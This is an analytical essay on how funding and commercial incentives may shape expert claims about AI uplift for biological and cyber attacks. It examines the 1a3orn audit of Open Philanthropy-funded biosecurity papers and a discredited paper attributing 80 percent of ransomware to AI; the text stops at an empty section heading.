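# Incentives, funding and motivated reasoning in expert claims about AI uplift

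## What the experts disagree about, and how an interest can shape a judgement

AI uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what they could do without it, usually with internet access alone. Suppose 30 out of 100 people can fix a broken dishwasher in an afternoon using a search engine, and 50 out of 100 similar people can do it using a chatbot. The uplift is 20 repairs per 100 people. It would be close to zero for plumbers, who can fix the machine either way, and zero for everyone if the repair needed a part that no shop had.

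An uplift trial is that same comparison run as an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel, explains that researchers cannot lawfully or safely ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they often set harmless stand-in tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Some disagreements about uplift are partly about definitions, because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had in mind help to people who mean harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also applies the word to weapons risks but gives no method for measuring it, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of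 one model over the last, with no human in the comparison.

Experts in biosecurity (protection against disease outbreaks, natural or deliberate) and in computer security disagree about how much AI helps an attacker, and many of them doubt each other's motives as well as evidence. Those who doubt that AI helps much say that raising alarm brings in grants and sales, while those who are worried say that playing down the risk protects research and products from new rules.

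Biosecurity experts disagree largely about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and cannot fully write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, treats it as a main obstacle to a biological weapon and argues that an AI's instructions do not supply it. Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon, but still took years to produce it, with help on site from the scientists who had designed it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that assessors give tacit knowledge too much weight. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering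 live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Neither the models' guidance nor the Stepnogorsk case settles the disagreement, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that accurate guidance is not enough, and the staff at Stepnogorsk had no AI to question when a batch failed. Opinions also vary widely among the dozen biosecurity experts in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews from around 2023 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. One dismissed worries about language models as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", and another said that the time left to solve major technical problems had collapsed.

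Security experts have more evidence to go on, since attackers already use AI and leave traces. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that AI separates ability from skill, so people without training, or the professional norms that come with it, can do what only experts could. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS in spring 2026, argues that AI mostly makes existing attacks faster and cheaper, and that fear of wholly new ones is misplaced. Even if that is right, faster and cheaper attacks still count as uplift. The same piece called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", which now looks wrong. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, was hearing from organisations in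 several sectors that attackers had used AI agents against them. The NCSC added that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", yet in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two camps accept many of the same facts but disagree about what people should fear and buy as a result.

### Who speaks, and who pays

Seven kinds of people speak as experts on uplift, and some people belong to more than one. For example, Richard Moulange, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, manages AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy institute, and is also a scientific contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*.

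| Who speaks | Who pays | What would suit the payer | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy institutes | Foundations, government contracts, company donors | For a foundation that works on catastrophes: the danger is grave and money can reduce it | Sponsors who want AI to spread quickly; a name for sobriety |
| Academic biologists | Universities, public research agencies | Research needs no new restrictions | Biodefence grants grow with the threat |
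| Government scientists and security agencies | Taxpayers, through ministers and legislatures | The threat justifies the budget | Ministers who promote the AI industry; the cost of a false alarm |
| Security vendors | Companies that buy their products | Attacks are getting worse and old defences fail | The product has to look equal to the attack |
| Incident responders, whom firms call in after a break-in | The victim, often through an insurer | The attacker was too sophisticated to stop | The next client needs a correct diagnosis |
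| AI developers | Investors and customers | The model is powerful, and safe to sell | Regulation, lawsuits, costly safeguards |
| Independent evaluators | Foundations, governments, sometimes the developers | For a safety funder: models are dangerous enough to need testing. For a developer: this one passed | Access to the next model depends on the developer's goodwill |

These are motives that a payer could have. They don't show that any expert has slanted a judgement to suit one, and in most rows an expert who wanted only to please the payer would have trouble knowing which conclusion the payer preferred.

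In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured. Olvera thinks the public debate is gloomier because the people who know most work in laboratories and government and seldom write for the public, which leaves the debate to advocacy and policy organisations, whose incentives favour the worst case. This explanation has some merit, but Olvera writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, so policy organisations can evidently publish reassuring conclusions too. RAND published Brent and McKelvey's warning, but one of its staff, Matt Sharkey, also supplied estimates for Olvera's essay.

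AI developers perhaps have the most conflicting incentives. A frightening test result advertises a powerful product, but it also costs money. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, or had early warning, that the models could give dangerous help with biology or chemistry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers also pay for some of the research used to judge them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has jointly funded an uplift trial. Security professionals disagree about developers' reports of misuse, which some treat as intelligence and others dismiss as marketing, according to Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*.

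Government evaluators depend on politicians. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body that tests advanced models for biological risks, faced a proposed budget cut of 35 percent. This gives it a reason to stress the danger, but also a reason not to annoy an administration that dislikes regulation. The NCSC also has a budget to defend, but its message would be odd for an agency trying to cause alarm. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne attributed this to old weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale, and denied that AI had created new ways to attack.

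In commercial security, fear of AI attacks clearly brings in money for in-house teams as well as vendors. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported that many corporate security chiefs were "flush with expanded budgets" to fend off such attacks, though many were also too overwhelmed to act, which doesn't help vendors. But some people in the industry play down the threat. Threat researchers writing in The Hacker News (2026) said they came across "AI attacks" mainly in posts on professional social media and hardly ever in their own monitoring data. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, written for the security firm TrustedSec, granted that Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws but criticised vendors for talking as if the old rules no longer applied.

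### Five routes from interest to opinion

People who say that money has shaped the experts' view usually mean one of five things, and often do not say which.

The crudest of the five is deliberate exaggeration or minimising, where an expert says what serves their interests but privately believes something else. People tend to hear this accusation when an expert's interests are mentioned. It is also the hardest of the five to establish, because it requires evidence of what the expert really thought.

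Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and they generally think harder and use the methods they consider best. People with a directional goal want a particular answer. They still try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a neutral onlooker, but they search their memory only for facts and rules that favour the answer they want. Kunda, borrowing a phrase, called the result an "illusion of objectivity". In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people found fewer strengths in a study when they wanted its conclusion to be false, and they were more willing to apply a sound statistical rule when it helped their side.

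On Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a decent justification for it, and they often give way when the contrary evidence is strong. So the bias should be greatest where evidence is thin, and evidence on uplift is thin for reasons that will not soon go away. Governments classify some of it, researchers withhold some as an information hazard (a true fact whose publication could help someone do harm), and incident reports seldom show whether AI or something else caused a trend. Olvera asked two experts how many people in American academic biology have the means to misuse viral genomes. Sharkey estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70. Nothing suggests that either had a motive to favour a high or low number, but an expert who did could sincerely defend either estimate.

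Kunda suggested that people who want a conclusion to be true ask themselves whether it is true, and then look for confirming examples, as people ordinarily do. That alone may bias their judgement. An expert who dislikes a trial that found no uplift asks whether it had too few participants, and one who dislikes a trial that found a lot asks whether the task was too easy. Both are good questions, and the bias lies in which studies the expert chooses to question. In one experiment that Kunda cites, telling people to be objective did not help, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias. Kunda admitted that the evidence for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad". In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that researchers have found motivated reasoning in expert scientists at least sometimes,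 and warns against seeing it only in people who disagree with us. If Kunda is right, we learn little from an expert's sincere assurance that money has not affected their view, because a biased expert would give the same assurance.

The other three routes can operate without anyone reasoning badly. The first is the selection of people, in which those who already hold a view choose, or get, the jobs and grants that go with it. Someone who thinks AI-assisted pandemics are unlikely, for example, will rarely seek a career preventing them. The second is the selection of research questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that assessments concentrate on the design of a biological agent and neglect production, scaling up and delivery, where a program is likely to fail. Even if every study of design were accurate, readers could still overestimate the overall uplift. Studying only the hardest stages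 would bias estimates downward. The third is selective publication and press coverage. Schneier found the June 2026 warning about AI and hacking from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance "more measured than some of the breathless headlines about it", and most people will have seen only the headlines.

The routes are hard to tell apart, as an invented case shows. A foundation called the Harbour Fund pays for research on AI uplift, and a journalist collects the published views of twenty experts. Eight of the ten experts the fund supports have written that uplift is large, compared with three of the ten it does not support.

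Several things could explain why eight of the ten funded experts write that uplift is large. Perhaps only three believe it, and the other five are lying because their grants are up for renewal. Those five may instead have begun as doubters, spent some years hoping each new study would come out a certain way, and come to believe what they write. They would then be honest, but mistaken about how they formed their opinion. Perhaps all eight held the view before the fund existed and were hired for it, in which case the money changed nobody's mind. Or the fund may pay only for studies of the steps where a chatbot is likely to help, and the eight report their results correctly but forget the steps that nobody was paid to study. Finally, the fund may in fact support twenty-seven researchers, of whom eight think uplift is large, roughly the same share as outside the fund. If its press office promotes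 those eight and only two of the nineteen doubters ever get into print, the journalist sees a skewed sample even though every expert is honest and unbiased.

Every version gives the same count of eight against three, so the journalist would need other records to tell them apart, such as what the eight had written before their first grant, or a full list of the people the fund supports. The same reasoning would apply if the funder were a trade body that feared new rules and the popular answer were "negligible".

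None of the five histories would show whether uplift is large, either. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A roofer who says that the roof leaks wants the work, but the roof may still leak, and the way to find out is to look at it. Kudelski Security, a security vendor with its own services to sell, made this point after the Mythos announcement, when it said that AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations but that this "doesn’t mean the claims are false". A suspect origin weakens the case for taking a claim on the expert's word alone, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

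## The charge that philanthropic money inflates biosecurity warnings

The Harbour Fund is invented, but critics think Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a real example. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's members worry about threats to human survival. Coefficient Giving has funded many of the organisations that warn about AI and biological weapons.

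The most detailed accusation came from the pseudonymous essayist 1a3orn, who wrote in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was paying for research "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world". 1a3orn thought the papers contained almost no evidence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a different complaint in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He said the funder's allies were telling lawmakers, "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." His main fear was that talk of catastrophe would draw Congress away from the harms AI was already doing, which could happen even if every warning were accurate.

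### What lay behind the footnotes

1a3orn audited *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, on whether developers should publish the weights of their most powerful models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. The paper gave biological weapons as one reason to hold some models back, and 1a3orn checked the evidence behind every citation on that subject. 1a3orn treated the paper as a fair sample of the field because AI policy people had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that the four people quoted praising it were all co-authors.

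The audit applied two tests. The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model gives people something they could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, the same comparison that defines uplift. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is what holds attackers back. Anyone can read about how an atomic bomb works, for example, but the hard part of building one is getting refined uranium. 1a3orn argued that if other obstacles make up 99.9 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1 percent.

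That arithmetic is too simple, because an attacker has to clear every hurdle and the chances of clearing each one multiply. Suppose one in ten would-be attackers finds a workable plan, and one in a hundred of those can carry it out in a laboratory. A chatbot that doubles the number with a workable plan could double the number of successful attacks, even though the laboratory work is still much harder than the planning. The increase disappears if the people with the laboratory skills would have found the plan anyway. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology made roughly this argument, doubting that many people could follow a model's complex instructions but not find the same information elsewhere.

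Some of the citations gave only background, such as two papers describing chemistry systems built around GPT-4, one of which used 17 tools designed by human experts. Other citations led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. It judged that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than internet access alone would, and that the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". 1a3orn thought this was the best evidence in the set, but still weak. Anthropic had not published the data, so outsiders could not tell what "small" meant, or whether anyone had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online.

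That left two papers that looked like science. One, an overview of how AI might assist biological misuse, speculated that a chatbot could have helped Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. But it left open whether chatbots taught such things better than search engines, and it called the risks "still largely speculative". The other, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology*, reported an exercise in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined ways to obtain one. No group tried the same task with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots had added anything.

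Other writers had nonetheless relied heavily on the student exercise. The policy paper cited it twice. The overview cited it too, as did a paper from the Center for AI Safety and a statement that the Helena Biosecurity project issued after an expert meeting. A reader counting footnotes would have mistaken one exercise with no comparison group for a body of research. The policy paper also cited the overview for the claim that highly capable models could make known biological weapons more accessible to non-experts, without indicating that the overview offered speculation and a call for experiments.

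While 1a3orn was writing, some of the same researchers released a second study. Participants with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had removed the safeguards from one version and trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers the chatbots suggested. The participants found several but not all of the necessary steps, which the researchers had already pieced together from public sources. This study also lacked a comparison group that used only the internet. After critics objected, the researchers posted a revised version stating that the extra virology training had made practically no difference, and 1a3orn noted that they reported no experiment to support this.

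A co-author of the second study, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, replied in the comments and conceded that the team had discussed a search-only group beforehand and decided against it, and that including one would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The co-author also agreed that a significant increase in risk from the open models of 2023 "does not follow from the paper". These concessions went against the co-author's own interest, and they more or less settle the question of method in 1a3orn's favour.

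But 1a3orn's evidence for the opposite view was weak. The claim that most of the alarming material was easy to find online rested on "a handful of Google searches" by someone who had just read the papers and knew what to look for. A student starting from nothing might have found much less. Nobody had run the comparison, so the sceptics had no measurement either.

### The reply that the warnings were about future models

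The SecureBio co-author thought that the main conclusion still held, because it concerned future models. In the co-author's view, a chatbot is valuable as a cheap tutor that can answer questions a laboratory beginner would otherwise take to a senior student, and it doesn't matter much that the facts are already public. The co-author asked sceptics whether they would also bet on chatbots having roughly no effect on drug research and general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

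The bet is a good challenge to anyone who thinks chatbots are useless in biology, but it doesn't settle what to do about open models. A reply in the thread pointed out that if the danger lies in ordinary laboratory help, closed models supply it too, because an attacker can phrase most of the questions innocently. The case for restricting open models in particular depends on the questions an attacker can't disguise, and neither side knew how much those mattered.

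Defenders of the policy paper also argued that it was about future models. They cited a footnote saying that the paper did not claim existing models were too risky or predict how risky the next generation would be. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction and made the essay's ending more tentative, but also found a passage in the same paper saying it was "prudent to assume" the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm. The footnote also said that developers should hold a model back if its risks outweighed its benefits, which no one disputes. One of the paper's co-authors then accepted the criticism of the biological literature it cited and of how strongly it had put the case.

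Critics sometimes overstated what the papers proposed. The policy paper did not recommend a ban on the open models of the day, and the second SecureBio study proposed that developers who release weights be liable for catastrophes and carry insurance against them. One participant in the thread thought compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, since few people who give software away could afford it.

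The forecast of more capable models was right, as the safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest. But the experiments weren't evidence for it, because a session with Llama 2 could not show what a model three generations later would do. The researchers could have made the same forecast without the experiments.

### One funder behind most of the papers

1a3orn then looked up who had paid for this work and found Open Philanthropy behind nearly all of it.

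| Work | What it offered as evidence of uplift | Grants 1a3orn traced |
|---|---|---|
| The student exercise | Chatbot answers, with no search-only group | About $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the authors worked |
| The overview of AI and biological misuse | Argument and historical examples | $77,000 to its author |
| The Helena Biosecurity statement | Mostly government documents and testimony | $500,000 to Helena |
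| The Center for AI Safety paper | A citation of the student exercise | At least $4 million to the center |
| The policy paper | Citations of the exercise, the overview and company statements | At least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI |

These sums come to about $11 million, although the essay refers to "at least tens of millions". Nearly all the money went to organisations, several of which work on many other subjects, and the essay does not show that any of it paid for a particular paper.

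1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder might sincerely have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous but, through an oversight, paid for experiments that could not show this, and policy writers might then have exaggerated the results. Alternatively, the funder might have wanted respectable-looking footnotes for a policy it already favoured, and "got what they paid for". The revised ending allows for something in between.

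The replies in the thread count against the idea that the funder told researchers what to conclude. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation that received Open Philanthropy money could remember only one project the funder had suggested, a set of case studies on standards, and none that colleagues had taken up to please it. Employees are in a position to notice what a funder asks for, so this testimony is worth more than an expert's assurance of being unbiased, which Kunda's work suggests is worth little. However, it comes from only one anonymous employee of one organisation.

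Open Philanthropy had also paid for work that pointed the other way. The essay praised a paper which argued that developing a usable weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing how one works. The paper's author was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which a commenter noted Open Philanthropy had funded. Another commenter cited a paper, also funded by Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk and that restricting access would not be effective. So the claim that the research would always give the same result is false if it covers everything the funder paid for. These examples don't answer 1a3orn's narrower complaint that the Oxford paper seemed not to have been discussed on the main forums for effective altruism and AI safety, or on the institute's own website. The people who might have learned from it were apparently not reading it.

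One commenter blamed bad habits more than money, saying that people in AI safety had deferred to one another on a subject outside their field. The commenter admitted to having taken headline results at face value. Such deference could produce the whole chain of citations without a donor's influence, though a donor who funds everyone in the chain makes it more likely that they know and trust each other.

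### Fellows in Congress and money for think tanks

In October 2023 Politico extended the charge from papers to people. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $5.5 million that April for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion. He was prominent in effective altruism and joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. In September a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate panel about AI and existential risk, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony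 from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND all denied that the money bought opinions. RAND's spokesman said strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, but according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document, however, said the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

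Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who followed the story, gave a more careful account of how the money might affect the debate in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Some RAND employees had said they feared their institution was becoming a vehicle for the movement's ideas, but Bordelon's understanding was that the grants often came with few conditions beyond "Here's the area we'd like you to focus on". In his account, problems arose later, when many think tanks were working on the same question and sceptics became reluctant to object on the record because they might want a grant themselves one day. Researchers who expected AI to be an ordinary technology, neither wonderful nor catastrophic, attracted little money or attention. Bordelon added that even critics considered most of the people involved true believers.

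Some critics suspect a profit motive, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and new rules might protect a leading AI company from smaller rivals. In 2023 Moskovitz promised that any returns would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Personal enrichment is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, though the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. It's also hard to see why an AI investor would promote the technology by warning about biological weapons, since the resulting safeguards are expensive.

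The charge became less accurate as it spread. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Politico had found many of the fellows listed on Horizon's own website. In a letter to RAND, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That gets the relationship backwards, because Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and its own funds came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

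### How much money there is

The funder publishes its grants, so part of the charge is easy to check. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a three-year, $4 million grant awarded in November 2024, a year after 1a3orn's essay. Open Philanthropy also lists $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and $450,000 for the Pandemic Center at Brown University. Much of this money pays for defences that would be useful against natural outbreaks, whether or not chatbots help attackers.

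The biosecurity total also leaves out some relevant grants. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a $10.5 million award under risks from advanced AI. Research on whether AI helps people make biological weapons could fall under either heading, so neither total shows how much the funder has spent on the question.

Nobody has precisely measured Open Philanthropy's share of private biosecurity money. In 2024 one of its contractors spent about 40 hours on a rough estimate. Foundations appeared to spend around $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined to include vaccines, disease surveillance and drug-resistant infections, and Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million of it, or 3 percent. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each gave roughly ten times as much. But the contractor thought, with low confidence, that donors connected with effective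 altruism probably supplied most of the philanthropic money for preventing bioterrorism and for biosecurity policy advocacy.

The size of government biosecurity spending is a poor defence against the charge. Governments spend far more than foundations on biosecurity in general, but an academic who wants a grant for a policy paper on chatbots can't easily get it from a vaccine budget. Vaccine developers have many possible funders, while a researcher who wants to write about AI and engineered pandemics may have one obvious place to apply.

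Applicants can also see what the funder believes. Coefficient Giving opened a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals by saying that AI "could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons". It is reasonable for a funder to explain its reasons this way, and the call was for work on preventing and responding to engineered threats. Still, someone who thinks the premise is wrong is less likely to apply.

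Olvera's complaint that incentives push advocacy and policy organisations towards worst cases doesn't depend on any particular donor. A group founded to prevent a catastrophe will plausibly find it hard to announce that the catastrophe is unlikely. But Olvera makes the complaint in a couple of sentences, without naming an organisation or a distorted claim. The essay also suggests a more innocent cause: AI researchers start by asking how AI could help someone build a weapon, while practitioners start with whatever most limits the builder, so they could reach different conclusions even with the same incentives.

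### Evidence that nobody else can see

Biosecurity researchers can explain thin published evidence in a way most fields cannot, because they withhold some of what persuades them as an information hazard. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, told 1a3orn that the field's behaviour makes more sense once one realises that its members based their views partly on things they cannot share. The employee also acknowledged that a person who has misread a dangerous example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder for others to catch.

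1a3orn accepted that such secrets exist but thought that they called for stricter standards. An organisation that wants laws passed on the strength of secret information, 1a3orn argued, must be "absolutely above reproach" in its "reasoning and evidence and funding and bias". It should say what would count as evidence against its view, invite trusted opponents to work with it, and pay them for their time. The SecureBio employee liked these proposals but answered that democracies already make laws about spying and nuclear secrets based on what intelligence agencies know. Another participant brought up Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reported that members of Congress from both parties raised a similar worry that December, warning a federal agency that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy".

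Secrecy justifies leaving a recipe out of a paper but not leaving out a comparison group, because researchers can keep the list of steps private and publish only how many each group found. The second SecureBio study had already withheld most of the details, and its co-author observed that this might allow the team to run the missing group afterwards, since later participants could not look up the answers in the paper.

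### Which route the facts fit

Nothing in the record suggests that the researchers were lying. It contains no leaked messages or expressions of private doubt, and several researchers publicly admitted errors when they could have kept quiet.

Motivated reasoning is possible but hard to show. The SecureBio team thought of a comparison that might have weakened its result and went ahead without it, which could reflect either motivation or haste. Kunda's remedy suggests it is better to ask whether the policy writers would have accepted a study without a comparison group if it had found chatbots useless. That seems unlikely. 1a3orn, who worried about restrictions on open models, might have trouble with the same question, having called the Oxford paper "great news if true" without giving it nearly the scrutiny that the alarming papers received.

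The evidence is better for selection. Open Philanthropy chose the subject, told applicants why it mattered and supported people who already cared about it. As the Washington Examiner noted in its otherwise critical report, donors often back people who already agree with them. That can fill a field with worried experts without changing anyone's mind. Selective citation has the most direct evidence, because anyone can follow the footnotes, as 1a3orn did, and see that an uncontrolled exercise and a hedged overview were cited to support policy. The money probably made the worried side larger and better organised than it would otherwise have been, but these facts don't show that it raised any individual's estimate of the danger.

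A RAND trial provided a small test of the charge. While it was under way, 1a3orn was asked about it in the 2023 thread and criticised its design for barring participants from using printed textbooks, which a model might have absorbed in training. 1a3orn also said readers might want to weigh RAND's Open Philanthropy money and Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust. Both the design and the connections should have favoured an alarming result. The trial nevertheless found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans between teams using AI and teams using the internet alone, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary.

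The papers that 1a3orn audited now matter mainly as history. They were about GPT-4, Llama 2 and other 2023 models, which are far behind those in use today. Researchers have since run uplift trials, some in real laboratories, that include the comparison group the early exercises lacked. Developers also test their own models before release. Today, neither the student exercise nor its flaws are good evidence about whether AI helps attackers.

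## The charge that security vendors sell fear of AI attacks

Foundations fund much of the writing about AI and biological weapons, but in computer security the money more often comes from customers. Many of the people who warn about AI attacks work for firms that sell protection against them, and critics suspect those firms of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. This suspicion predates AI, and the industry has an abbreviation, FUD, for selling through fear, uncertainty and doubt. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, wrote that the industry had spent years trying to escape FUD.

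A security vendor's software runs on its customers' computers and sends back details of what it blocks. Its staff also investigate break-ins, usually under a promise of confidentiality. The vendor therefore sees attacks that academics, journalists and even governments do not, and it publishes some of its findings in free reports. Journalists quote these reports and potential customers read them. If a report makes readers worry about a new kind of attack, the vendor can sell them a product meant to stop it. Outsiders can rarely check the findings, because the vendor keeps the raw data and the victims prefer to stay anonymous.

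On 3 November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender published Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation of attacks by a ransomware group called 3AM. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) *3AM Hits European Schools* described an operation in which a person and an AI agent shared the work, and called it the first case of its kind that the company had investigated. The long, technical account appeared on a page with a link inviting readers to contact an expert. Woollacott (2026) covered the story in the trade press the next morning, in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*. Defenders learned something and Bitdefender got publicity. But a report that nothing much happened last month brings very little publicity, so vendors have a reason to publish alarming findings and withhold dull ones.

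### The paper that blamed AI for 80 percent of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) gave the critics their best example. Two of the working paper's four authors, Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker, worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre in MIT's business school. The other two worked for the vendor Safe Security, which one of them, Vidit Baxi, had co-founded. The paper reported 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to criminals who used AI. Its summary went further, claiming that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and that AI was now automating whole attacks with little human help.

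The figure of 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight criminal groups that the authors had classed as users of AI. Every attack by one of those groups counted, even if it showed no sign of AI and the group used AI only for unrelated tasks.

The total of 2,811 is also odd. It is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in one of the paper's tables, though most readers would take it for a broad sample of ransomware.

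| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI | What the authors cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI attacks by the group in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
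| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Vendor's blog post about stopping the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Vendor's page about one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Vendor's report on an "alleged" AI-powered group |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The 80.83 percent figure is the share of ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. The paper's table of all ten is headed "AI Associated", and counting all ten would make the figure 100 percent. The paper does not explain why Play and Medusa were left out of the count.

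Only two of the eight citations mention AI in their titles. The one for Akira was a prediction about 2025, which is poor evidence about attacks in 2024. The other was for Funksec, which carried out less than 3 percent of the attacks. The authors also treated ordinary criminal competence as AI. They attributed LockBit's attacks at night and at weekends to autonomous decision-making, and Clop's skipping of unimportant files to AI targeting. Neither requires AI, since a program can do both with a clock and a list of file types. They even described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

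Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to break-ins for a living, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Beaumont monitored many of the groups in the paper and said the claim about their use of AI was untrue. Beaumont called the genre "cyberslop", meaning baseless claims about AI threats that trusted institutions make for profit.

Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry, made the more damaging criticism. He wrote on LinkedIn that the paper seemed to count any group known to use AI for anything, and that it never explained how even that was established. Without a definition or a method, nobody could check or correct the number. Hutchins also pointed out that several of the groups cited in the paper had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. That mistake was embarrassing but did not affect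 the percentage, because all eight groups in the count were active in 2024.

Beaumont then claimed slightly more than his evidence supported. In a post that *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces, he argued that serious incident responders still trace break-ins to stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". But a stolen password only explains how the criminal got in, not whether a chatbot helped write the email used to steal it or the program that locked the files.

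### Which board, and whose money

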